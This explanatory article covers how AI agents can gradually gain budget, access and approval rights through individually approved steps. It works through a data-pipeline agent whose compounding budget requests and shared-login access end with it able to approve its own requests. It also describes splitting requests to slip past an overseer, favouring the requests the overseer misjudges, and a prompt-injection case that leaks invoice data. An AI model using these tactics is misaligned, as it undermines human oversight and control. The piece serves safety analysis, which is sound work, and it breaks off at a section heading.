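# Incremental power accumulation by AI agents through individually approved actions

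## What does it mean to gain power through approved steps?

Incremental power accumulation is the gradual growth of an AI agent's resources, access or influence through actions that its overseer approved one at a time. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, changing files and asking for permissions. Its overseer is the person, group or AI system that judges those actions. Many agents work behind an approval gate, a check that lets an action run only if a person or a program accepts it. An overseer can decide every request sensibly and still end up with an agent that holds far more power than anyone would have granted it at once. OpenAI described the general pattern in July 2026 when discussing one of its own models, saying that each step can look acceptable by itself while the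 sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

### Hugh and Arthur

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed an imaginary agent that chooses its actions entirely by approval. The agent, Arthur, has a human overseer named Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh need not be present, since Arthur mostly relies on predictions and Hugh supplies an actual rating only now and then.

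Christiano called this an approval-directed agent, in contrast to a goal-directed one, which picks actions for the outcomes they lead to. In chess, the goal-directed agent plays the moves that win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Arthur does something only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well he plays. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's essay, lists reasons Hugh would still want such an assistant. Arthur may make billions of small decisions each second, and the Hugh in Arthur's predictions can think hard about each one. That hypothetical Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh's abilities can also grow over time, with one approval-directed agent helping to define a better overseer for the next.

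How the agent, Arthur, behaves depends a good deal on how his overseer, Hugh, rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. The rating needs to reflect how bad a collapse would be, which neither a ranking alone nor a yes-or-no approval gate does.

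### Why Christiano expected such an agent to stay correctable

The attraction of the design was safety. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an agent "corrigible" if it helps people check whether they built the right thing, fix it if they didn't, and "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". Hugh wants all of that, and Arthur does what Hugh would rate highly, so Arthur acts to keep Hugh in control without needing a separate rule. When Hugh presses the off button, Arthur switches off because that is what Hugh prefers. By contrast, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any system with a fixed goal will protect that goal from modification, since an agent with a different goal would stop working towards the present one.

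Arthur doesn't need a detailed picture of Hugh for this to work. Arthur needs very little insight to predict that Hugh would object to lies or to a disabled off button. Even if Arthur's picture of Hugh is slightly wrong, Arthur still knows that Hugh would want it corrected, and so helps correct it. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a design that starts out close enough to right tends to move closer. He contrasted it with an agent that cooperates only because it happens to share Hugh's long-term values. In that case, a small difference between their values is enough to make the agent and Hugh opponents.

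Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to have mild effects. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Christiano thought, Arthur will be lackadaisical, and somebody will soon notice unless Hugh has approved actions that conceal the problem. By contrast, a goal-directed agent given the wrong goal has a motive to hide the error. But Hugh's apathy is less reassuring when the actions he approves are requests for money and access, because his inattention can then leave Arthur with plenty of both.

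Christiano acknowledged that the argument was loose, calling the 2017 post "rambling" and its central picture "not at all formal". He set aside whether Arthur's predictor would stay reliable in situations unlike those it learned from. He also relied on the claim that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to overall behaviour he would approve of. The data-pipeline example below casts doubt on that claim.

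Byrnes (2026) cautiously defends the proposal in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He rejects the training scheme Christiano attached to it, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), but thinks the core intuition may survive. An agent that tries to maximise the eventual verdict of a human, Hugh, has a reason to manipulate him. An agent that submits each plan to Hugh as he is now has no such reason, because Hugh, not yet brainwashed, would give a plan to brainwash him a bad rating. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. The agent would evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person, so it needs a learned model of Hugh, and the model's ratings may differ from his. Hugh also cannot usefully rate a plan built on concepts he has never met. Byrnes says he does not know whether the approach leads to safe AI.

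Both problems matter for power accumulation. Christiano's Arthur acts on what Hugh would say after considering the matter at length. After that much thought, Hugh might well notice that this is the sixtieth request of its kind. An approval gate records what an actual manager clicked, perhaps after a minute's thought, and a stand-in that learned from those clicks would learn the manager's habit of approving small requests. So an agent behind an approval gate may not be approval-directed in Christiano's sense, and his reasons for optimism may not apply to it.

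### Power

Power here means resources, access or influence that let an agent do more. This is close to Carlsmith's definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where power is roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Examples include money, computing time, passwords and a say in other people's decisions. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term because "power-seeking" brings tyrants to mind.

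He distinguishes power from harm with the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system has gained no power and is no more able to resist being fixed than it was before. It would gain power if it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A.

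### The data pipeline

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its data pipeline, the set of nightly jobs that collect sales records, clean them and load them into tables for other teams. The agent starts with a computing budget of $100 a day. When it needs more, it asks its overseer, an engineering manager, for a 3% increase over its current budget. Over many months it makes this request 100 times, and the manager agrees every time.

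The first rise adds $3 a day and the hundredth adds about $56, because each 3% rise applies to a budget that includes all the earlier ones. After 100 rises, the budget has grown by a factor of 1.03 to the power of 100, or about 19.2, to about $1,922 a day. Adding up the percentages would give only $400. Over a full year, spending comes to $36,500 at the starting rate and roughly $701,000 at the final rate.

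Every request has a decent reason. One comes because the company opened a new sales region, another because a supplier changed its file format and the agent had to reprocess a month of records, and a third because the morning jobs were finishing after the analysts had started work. A manager who turned down a 3% increase requested for any of these reasons would look petty.

The manager also lets the agent run jobs under a shared service account, a login that belongs to a group of programs instead of a person. The pipeline has been breaking at night whenever one engineer's password expires, and other pipelines already use the account. Later, an administrator adds the same account to the list of reviewers for routine requests, because the human reviewers are on leave, requests are piling up, and a small checking program that runs under the account can clear the simple ones.

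The administrator meant the approval right for the checking program, but the agent can also run jobs under that account. The agent can therefore approve routine requests, including its own requests for a 3% budget rise if the company counts those as routine. Nobody decided that it should be able to do this. Its power has grown even if it has not used the right or noticed it.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that the old computer security rule of least privilege (give each user only the permissions the task requires) falls short for agents, because permissions that look innocuous one by one can combine into something risky. One such property is what he calls "gatekeeping", where an agent may lack access to sensitive data but have the authority to approve someone else's access. Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss this. The worry is older than AI agents.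 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, whose model Parisel cites, asked whether a user can gain a given right through a series of permitted changes, and showed that this is difficult to decide in general unless the system is restricted.

### When the build-up counts as a failure

The example illustrates a failure with three conditions: the overseer approved every step, no step looked like a bid for power when it came up, and the overseer would have refused a single request for all the resulting power.

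The last condition depends on when one imagines asking. On the first day, the manager would certainly have refused a nineteenfold budget, a shared login and a reviewer's seat, but would have refused the budget even if it later proved necessary. If the company's records really did grow nineteenfold, then $1,922 may simply be what the job costs, and a long run of small approvals was a sensible way to find that out. A fairer test is whether the overseer would approve the whole package at the time of the latest step, with everything then known. The manager might approve the budget alone, but almost certainly not the budget together with the power to approve budgets. Gradual growth is therefore not proof of failure, and an overseer who refused all of it would have a broken pipeline.

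Gaining power through approved steps differs from both a break-in and a single harmful act. An agent that steals a password or escapes the closed environment it should be running in takes something nobody granted, and it breaks a rule at an identifiable moment. The data pipeline's log contains no such moment, because every entry was approved. If the manager approves a command that deletes the customer table, that one judgment was wrong, and a better one would have prevented the damage. In the pipeline it is hard to name a step the manager should have refused, since the fortieth rise was about as reasonable as the thirty-ninth.

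Carlsmith's list of ways an AI system might seek power begins with overt ones, such as breaking out of containment and hacking, but it also includes subtler ones, such as making humans more reliant on the system. His definition covers only *active efforts* to gain or keep power that arise from problems with the system's objectives. The failure described here is broader, because the pipeline agent may have made no such effort.

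### Three origins

The same log of approvals could result from drift that nobody intended, a tendency that training rewarded, or a plan by an agent with its own aims.

Drift happens with human staff all the time. TechTarget's *privilege creep* entry describes how employees who change jobs within a company receive new access rights, keep the old ones for the handover, and rarely lose them afterwards. Access that outlasts the task it was granted for is a standing permission, and the pipeline agent's use of the service account becomes one as soon as the company fixes its password problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent has not changed, because the circumstances or evidence that justified it have. It also gives a reason to expect worse drift with agents than with people.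 Trusted employees often notice an exceptional situation and hold back on their own, and an organisation cannot assume that an agent will. In an abstract that *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes with approval, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole, that humans could lose control gradually without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems.

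A trained tendency is a habit of asking for more that the agent acquired because asking for more led to reward. Agents with bigger budgets finish more jobs on time, and if finished jobs earn reward, training may strengthen whatever led to the bigger budget, without any scheming by the agent. Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or finding the hiders, yet both teams learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps, because controlling them decided who won. This is only indirect evidence about agents whose steps are approved one by one, since the hide-and-seek agents earned reward for results, with no overseer judging single moves, and the set-up seems designed to see whether tool use would emerge. Whether training on the approval of single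 steps also rewards gains in power is disputed.

The third origin is a plan. An agent that wants something the overseer doesn't want might ask for 3% a hundred times because it expects the overseer to refuse a single request for everything. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions an agent must meet before it would deliberately seek power. It must make plans, act on them, stick to them, and consider plans that involve gaining power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. It must also prefer the attempt to its best honest alternative, given how much it wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes the steps required, and how bad failure would be.

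Carlsmith illustrates the last condition with an employee who wonders whether to hack the payroll for $10 million, with even odds of success and a life on the run if it works. Her calculation changes a great deal if she goes through approved steps instead. She has hardly anything to feel squeamish about, since every request is legitimate, and she loses almost nothing if a 3% rise is refused. But this route takes patience. An agent has to hold on to its aim across a hundred separate requests, and Carlsmith thinks that many tasks people give to AI systems are too short to encourage that, though looking after a pipeline has no end date.

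An overseer cannot tell from the log whether drift, a trained habit, or a plan produced the agent's gains. Taking some of them away would be more informative. If the manager cuts the budget back to $500 and removes the account from the reviewer list, an agent that had merely drifted would keep working with less. An agent with a trained habit would probably start asking for 3% again. An agent with a plan might do the same, wait, or look for a route that the manager checks less closely.

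## Does approving every step amount to approving the result?

Christiano thought that approving every step amounts to approving the result, provided that Hugh is coherent. He said this in passing in the 2014 essay, while arguing that even Arthur's internal calculations could run on approval, and compared it to the way steps that each maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it. He didn't explain what coherence would require of Hugh. It can be defined so that the claim is true, but Hugh would then have to get a great deal right.

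### When the steps do add up

Let V be how good the overseer would consider a situation if he knew all the facts and thought hard about them, including what the situation is likely to lead to. Suppose he rates each step by how much it changes V. If V starts at 500 and the data pipeline's steps take it to 510, then 507, then 520, the ratings are +10, −3 and +13. They add up to 20, which is 520 − 500. The values in between cancel because each is added in one rating and subtracted in the next. This is called a telescoping sum, and for a trajectory of any length the ratings total V(end) − V(start).

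Therefore, if each of a hundred steps is an improvement, they cannot add up to a loss. If every 3% rise in the budget really left the company better off, given everything else the agent held at the time, then the company is better off at $1,922 a day than it was at $100, even if the higher figure would have looked alarming on the first day.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting reward, a quantity like V is known as a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that designers can add a reward equal to the change in any potential without altering which behaviour is best. Any other kind of added reward may alter it, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the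 bottom and the top and not on the path. It also proves that, for trajectories that never end, if the total doesn't depend on the path, the ratings must be changes in some potential. This suggests calling Hugh's ratings coherent if any two routes from the same start to the same situation earn the same total.

An easy way to test step-by-step rewards is to add them up over a round trip, which should total zero. Suppose the manager gives 0 when the agent asks for a harmless permission and +1 when it hands one back, because he likes tidiness. The agent can then ask for the same permission and return it every morning, and its total rises by 1 a day while nothing changes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar case, in which designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal and it learned to circle the goal forever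 without finishing. If the cyclist had lost as much reward for moving away as it gained for moving closer, circling would have added nothing to its total.

Another mistake is to rate how good things are after a step instead of how much the step improved them. Marklund and colleagues give a small example with three situations. The agent starts in a common one worth 0, passes through an intermediate one worth −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, after which it spends a long time back in the common situation. If the ratings give even a little credit to the intermediate situation for being on the way to the goal, the agent gets the highest ratings by staying there forever. That earns an average reward of −1, the worst possible. They prove this only for this example, when the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, but they expect the problem to be much more common. They also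 point to an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that climbed a ladder on its way to a key and stayed on the top rung because its learned ratings were high there. Similarly, a manager who gives good marks every week that a database move is "nearly finished" rewards the agent for never finishing it.

Ratings of the right kind also have to be accurate. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and others on ratings that compare an action with the best one available. Exact ratings of this kind leave the best behaviour unchanged, but agents that maximised learned approximations of them did badly in a set of test environments. So the claim about coherence is a theorem about perfect ratings, and the kind of errors the overseer makes matters a lot.

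### Letting small losses go

Most managers let small losses pass. Suppose this one approves any request that costs the company less than $5 a day. After 100 approvals, the company could be losing almost $500 a day, or about $182,500 a year, without the manager ever breaking his rule. In general, an overseer who accepts a loss of up to e at each step permits a total loss of up to T × e over T steps. The pipeline has no end date, so neither T nor the permitted loss has a limit.

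He could halve his tolerance with each request, accepting a loss of $5 the first time, $2.50 the second, and so on. His total losses could then never pass $10. But by the twentieth request he would be refusing any loss over a thousandth of a cent, which nobody would do.

The agent also partly controls the number of steps. A change that costs the company $240 a day would fail as one request and pass as sixty requests of $4. Training has produced similar splitting in a much simpler setting. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes language models that solved problems in written steps, with a reward that depended partly on how many of the steps a second model judged correct. The models learned to break simple operations into needless sub-steps, because a long run of trivially correct steps raised the average. Under a different formula, they put the whole solution into a single step, which scored one out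 of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports models putting everything into one step when the scoring happened to penalise answers for having more steps, however long each step was. These models were solving maths problems, not requesting money, and none of them gained any power, but the results do show that an overseer who scores steps should not let the agent decide what counts as a step.

*Stop Summation* recommends using the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum, so that one bad step lowers the score of the whole solution. That makes sense for a proof, which one false line invalidates. It doesn't help with the data pipeline, where even the worst step is a reasonable 3% rise.

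### Errors that lean one way

An overseer with no tolerance for losses still makes mistakes, and their combined effect depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose the manager misjudges each request by $1 a day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, at random. After 100 requests the errors mostly cancel. Their variances add up to 100, so the typical total error is the square root of that, or $10 a day. If he instead overrates every request by $1 a day, the total error is $100 a day. After 10,000 requests, the total is typically $100 a day if the errors are random and $10,000 a day if he always overrates.

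Even a slight bias eventually outweighs random error. If the manager's errors are typically $1 and he is also 10 cents too generous on average, the total bias equals the typical total random error at step 100 and exceeds it from then on. An auditor would need to check about 400 of his decisions to clearly distinguish a 10-cent bias from random error, but the budget in the pipeline has grown nineteenfold after 100.

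There are good reasons to expect a lean towards approval. The requester writes the request, and so includes the benefits but often leaves out the drawbacks. The benefit of a bigger budget also appears the next morning, when the sales tables load on time, whereas the harm from one more shared login may appear in two years or never. And because the same manager reads the same form every time, the errors are unlikely to be independent.

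### A limit that moves with the budget

If the company, worried about runaway spending, forbade any rise of more than 5%, the rule would never stop the pipeline agent, which only asks for 3% at a time. The rule would even allow 100 rises of 5%, which would take the budget from $100 to about $13,150 a day. It fails because the baseline, which is what the manager compares each request with, moves up with every approval, so the next request always looks as small as the last. If the company had fixed the baseline at the original $100, the rule would have stopped the second request, for $106.09.

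That would have been a silly outcome too, because the company really did open new sales regions. Later sections return to the choice of baseline. As for whether the steps add up, the manager's percentages do telescope, since multiplying them together gives exactly 19.2, but his rule never uses that product.

The set of actions that need approval can shift in the same way. Many agent products let a user approve an action once and then stop asking about similar ones. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured how fast this adds up by running agents through ordinary, harmless tasks and then counting the actions that would have needed approval at the start but no longer did. After 64 tasks, the shares of such actions were 12% and 11% under two of the four approval schemes it compared. This growth was slow, and none of it came from a request for wider permission.

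### Grants that are harmless apart

The shared login and the reviewer's seat are a different kind of failure, since nothing about them is gradual. Suppose the agent's use of the login is worth 10 to the company, and a seat on the reviewer list is worth 5 if the program holding it can't make requests of its own. An agent with both can approve its own budget, which the manager would value at −1,000. Anyone who knows about the login and rates the seat by the true change in V gets −1,000 − 10 = −1,010 and refuses. The administrator rated the seat at +5 by comparing an agent with only the seat to an agent with nothing.

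Combinations of individually approved steps get past only an overseer who doesn't see what the agent already holds. Stepwise approval can handle these combinations if the overseer sees the relevant history with each step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request is suspicious, since the agent is allowed to use the tool and the auditor is an approved recipient. Sending the file is forbidden only because of where its contents came from. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as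 opposed to a local violation, which is visible in the request itself.

They tested how history affects reviewers by asking 80 volunteers to judge a mix of safe and unsafe requests of both sorts. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and 24.2% when the display also explained the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from seeing the instructions and the log, which fits the argument above. But even with the combined effect explained, the volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so they were far from computing V.

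Even a complete history of an agent's actions won't reveal one class of violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers a colleague Tuesday at ten. That message is acceptable on its own, as is any other it might have sent. But if the assistant would have offered a different slot had the user's busy hour been an ordinary meeting instead of a confidential interview, its choice of slot leaks the secret. The violation appears only when the two runs are compared. The paper proves that no monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can catch a violation of this kind. In its tests, nine language models acting as judges approved almost all the individual actions but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

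This result probably doesn't extend to the build-up of power, because the budget, the login and the reviewer's seat are all facts about a single run that somebody could list on one page. Pandey and colleagues themselves count breaches of cumulative consent and delegated authority among the failures a monitor can catch from one run, if it records enough.

### When the overseer changes

So far we have assumed that V stays the same while the agent works. Suppose that on the first day the manager rates the danger of letting the agent approve its own routine requests at −1,000 and the convenience at +20. After a quiet year, he rates the danger at only −10 and the convenience still at +20, so the step now totals +10 and he approves it. By his first-day ratings, it totals −980. The difference of 990 comes from his change of mind, which nobody submitted as a request or rated.

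His change of mind may be sound. A year without an incident is evidence, and a good overseer should learn from it. It may also be unsound, for instance if he formed his impression from weekly summaries that the agent wrote. Christiano relied on Hugh to give manipulation a bad rating. That works when manipulation is a step Hugh can recognise, but less well when every summary is accurate and the manager just gets used to what the agent is doing.

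Dependence is worse, since it can trap even an overseer with excellent judgment. Suppose the agent has gradually rewritten the nightly jobs and the two engineers who understood the old ones have left. Whenever a supplier changes a file format, the manager can refuse the agent's proposed fix and lose $50 a day in broken reports, or accept it and lose $30 a day in extra running costs. He correctly accepts, because that loses $20 a day less. After 100 such decisions, the company is $3,000 a day worse off than before the first, though each decision was right. The telescoping argument doesn't protect him because it only works if he compares the next situation with the present one, and he is comparing approval with refusal. His mistake, if he made one, was letting refusal become so expensive, which may have happened without any request for his approval.

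### The self-torturer

In each of these cases the overseer lacks something, such as information, a steady standard or the freedom to say no. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who lacks none of these and still reaches a terrible outcome. The man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings. Each week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back.

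Each week, one more click feels no different and pays $10,000, so he clicks. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such constant pain that he would gladly give back all the money to have the device off. He knew where he was heading, because at the start of each week he could try other settings, including zero, before the dial went back to its place.

Someone who trusts the telescoping sum will reply that the self-torturer must have made a mistake. If the end is worse than the start, the thousand changes in V add up to less than zero, so at least one click lowered V, whether or not he could feel it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that defenders of orthodox rational choice theory have to say something like this, and so must deny that it is always reasonable, in a one-off choice between neighbouring settings, to take the higher one and the money. This is uncomfortable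 to deny, since nobody can say which click was the bad one.

Quinn's own answer was that the man should make a sensible plan at the outset, say to stop at 300, and stick to it. Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds a person when the time comes, as long as it correctly anticipated the facts. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason for sticking to the plan, that the man can foresee he will regret giving it up. White objects that this explains too little, because a man who never makes a plan and just assumes he will stop in time has obviously gone wrong when he reaches 1,000, even though he has broken no plan. White proposes judging the man by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted one.

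Tenenbaum and Raffman go further in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They say the man has a vague project, living a life reasonably free of pain, which no particular click ruins, just as no particular hour of typing is essential to writing a book. In their view, his whole pattern of choices is irrational, though no single choice is. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that this may be only the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, the case is no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each advance is better than staying put by the man's own preferences, but argues that advancing can still be something he ought not to do.

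If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a manager with an aim as vague as "keep the agent's power reasonable" could decide every request faultlessly and still fail, so Christiano's claim is false for such a manager. If the orthodox reply is right, the claim can still be true, but when the manager fails, at least one approval was wrong, and he can't tell which by looking at each one separately. Either way, he has to look beyond the individual request.

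Unlike the self-torturer, the manager can usually reverse earlier steps by cutting the budget back, though he loses that advantage once refusal becomes expensive. But it is harder for him to justify sticking to a plan. The self-torturer learns nothing new from week to week, so a plan to stop at 300 is as good in week 300 as it was in week one. Each of the agent's requests comes with a new fact, such as a new region or a changed file format, and Quinn allowed new facts as a reason to revise a plan.

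### Why the highest-rated action is often an underrated risk

The manager in these examples reviews requests as they come. If an agent instead picks the highest-rated of many possible requests, the manager's errors do much more harm, even if they are random and unbiased.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 requests, each of which would leave the company $1 a day worse off, and the manager's rating of each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of about $1. If the agent picked a request at random, the manager would correctly rate it as a loss about 84% of the time. If the agent instead picks the request it expects him to rate highest, and predicts him well, it will pick the one he overrates most. The largest of 100 such errors is about $2.50, so the request looks like a gain of $1.50 a day. After 100 rounds, each with a new set of requests, the company is losing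 $100 a day, while the manager's ratings add up to a gain of about $150 a day. No one deceived the manager, but choosing requests by their expected rating favoured the ones he overrated.

The manager also misjudges some kinds of request more than others, and the agent will tend to favour the kind the manager judges least accurately. In the expiring password example, the agent could rewrite the jobs to run under a narrow account of their own, which has a benefit of 10 and a downside of 4 that everyone can see. Or it could use the shared login, which has the same benefit, a visible downside of 1 and a real downside of 15. The manager would rate these options 6 and 9, but their true values are 6 and −5. An agent that maximises approval would choose the login, even with no interest in power, because the manager finds the downside of access harder to see than the downside of labour.

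An agent behind an approval gate needs only a pass, not the highest rating. If it proposes whatever the task calls for and accepts refusals, it exploits the manager's errors far less than an agent that maximises approval, and most of the bad requests in the example fail. But if it keeps trying requests until something passes, it will get a bad one through after about six attempts. A gate also doesn't restrain an agent whose requests meet the threshold. An agent that maximises approval would ask for a 2% rise if the manager liked that slightly better than 3%. An agent that wants a bigger budget for its own reasons, and only has to stay under a 5% limit, would ask for 4.9% every time and reach nearly $12,000 a day after 100 requests. The main danger is therefore mistaken ratings with an agent that maximises approval, and a loose threshold with one that only has to pass.

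Christiano wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. He proposed that the agent's internal steps, including its search, should also follow Hugh's approval. Hugh wouldn't approve of searching thousands of options for ones he misjudges, so the agent wouldn't do it. This would remove the pressure in the password example only if the agent also noticed that the login's drawbacks seem small because they are hard to see. An agent that had merely learned to predict the manager's ratings would have no reason to notice this, since 9 is the rating the manager would give.

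## Does training on approval of single steps reward gaining power?

The agents discussed so far already knew what their overseers would approve. An agent can also be trained on its overseer's ratings, which then affect what it tries next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards that arrive later can reinforce an earlier step. In myopic training, only the feedback on a step reinforces that step. Some safety researchers like this because an agent would seem to have no reason to gather money or access for later use if the later benefits never reinforce the gathering.

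In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo disputed this in *Arguments against myopic training*. His fellow researchers Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Abram Demski replied at length in the comments.

### The overseer has to look ahead

Ngo argues that an agent that gets no credit for later results can learn about them only through the feedback on each step. To train such an agent to do long tasks well, the overseer therefore has to rate each step by how far it leads towards situations she values. Money, access and tools help bring about almost any such situation, so a competent overseer will give high ratings to steps that gain them, and the agent will learn to take those steps. The agent ends up seeking power for the same reason an ordinary agent would, except that the overseer, not the agent, predicted that power would be useful later.

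Ngo also thought the forecasting would be a heavy burden. Suppose the agent sends an email and nobody can yet tell whether it was good. In ordinary training, the overseer can give it 0 and reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives. In myopic training, she has to score the email right away. Ngo thought that if AlphaGo's developers had needed to understand the merit of each move before teaching it to the program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, the project would have taken years or decades longer. He expected myopic training to lead to much worse performance with no clear gain in safety.

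This can happen even when the overseer is careful. The manager of the data pipeline is right that a bigger budget gets the morning reports out on time, and if he rates requests by how much they help, he teaches the agent to ask for bigger budgets.

### Picking berries

Ngo and Shah argued about an agent that collects berries, and some numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose the agent has one basket. At each step it can pick 1 berry or build a second basket, which brings in nothing that step but lets it pick 2 berries a step from then on. A berry picked one step later counts 0.9 times as much as a berry now, one picked two steps later counts 0.81 times as much, and so on. The 0.9 is the discount factor, γ.

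With two baskets, the agent can collect 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ..., which totals 20. Building the basket is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Picking now and building at the next step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Never building is worth 10. An overseer who rates each step by the highest total it can lead to will give 18 to building and 17.2 to picking. An agent that maximizes only its next rating will therefore build the basket.

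Ngo showed that this holds generally. Let M be the approval function, so that M(s,a) is the rating for action a in situation s. For any M, there is a reward function R under which an ordinary far-sighted agent prefers exactly the same actions:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and the last term is the best rating available there. The formula is the standard definition of an action's optimal long-run value, rearranged. It gives the right answers for the berries:

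| Situation | Action | Rating M | Best rating at the next step | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One basket | Pick | 17.2 | 18 | 17.2 − 0.9 × 18 = 1 |
| One basket | Build | 18 | 20 | 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 |
| Two baskets | Pick | 20 | 20 | 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 |

The rewards in the last column are the berries collected. Myopic training on these ratings favours the same behaviour as ordinary training on berries.

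Now suppose the overseer doesn't want the agent to have a second basket. To stop it from building one, she has to take more than 0.8 off the rating for building. Putting the basket off by one step loses only 0.8, but the agent faces the same choice at the next step. If she deducts as much every time, she ends up with 10 instead of 18, because the losses from the delays are 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 and so on, which add up to 8.

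She would also need a stronger objection than 0.8 to justify this. Suppose she thinks a second basket does as much harm as losing 2 berries. Building is then worth 16, and picking now and building later is worth 1 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.4, so she should still let the agent build. Refusing makes sense only if the harm exceeds 8. A one-off penalty in an ordinary reward function would also have to exceed 8 to stop the agent from building. This fits a point Ngo made to Turner, that a reward function can penalise unauthorised gains in power as well as approval can, provided the overseer is equally good at noticing them.

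The answer also depends on how far ahead she looks. If γ is below 0.5, picking forever is worth more than building, so she will rate picking higher. The agent then never acquires a second basket, and in the long run she gets half the berries she would get with two.

### What the equivalence leaves open

The formula proves that approval and reward can express the same preferences over actions, but not that approval tends to favour power. Turner imagined giving every action in every situation a random rating between 0 and 1. The formula converts those ratings into a reward function too, but the agent that maximises it just takes whichever actions were rated highly, and there is no reason to think it would accumulate anything. Turner summarised that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, and every way of behaving is optimal for some reward function, but most ways of behaving don't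 seek power. So the argument has to depend on how overseers arrive at their ratings.

The equivalent reward function can also be very strange. Suppose the overseer lowers the rating for building by 1, to 17, and leaves picking at 17.2. The formula then gives a reward of −1 for building and 1.72 for picking with one basket, though picking still brings in only one berry. Hardly anyone would write such a reward function, but an overseer who slightly dislikes the basket could produce the equivalent ratings without thinking about it. Ratings and reward functions can express the same things, but people may be much more likely to express some of them through one than through the other.

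Shah accepted the equivalence and saw no reason to use it. Approval already shows the agent which step deserved the credit. Converting approval into reward discards that information, so the agent has to work it out again.

Ngo himself noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training. An ordinary agent that could raise its feedback later has a reason to steer towards that opportunity. A myopic agent might learn to interfere when the chance comes up, but wouldn't go out of its way to create the chance. Ngo thought this mattered little in practice, because an agent would be unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its training code if its developers took basic precautions.

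The data pipeline allows a simpler form of interference. If the company trains the agent on approvals and the agent gets onto the reviewer list, it can reward itself by approving its own requests. Ordinary training would give some of the credit for those later approvals to the step that got the agent onto the list, but myopic training would not. This is an advantage of myopic training even if the agent knows nothing about training code.

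### Small errors

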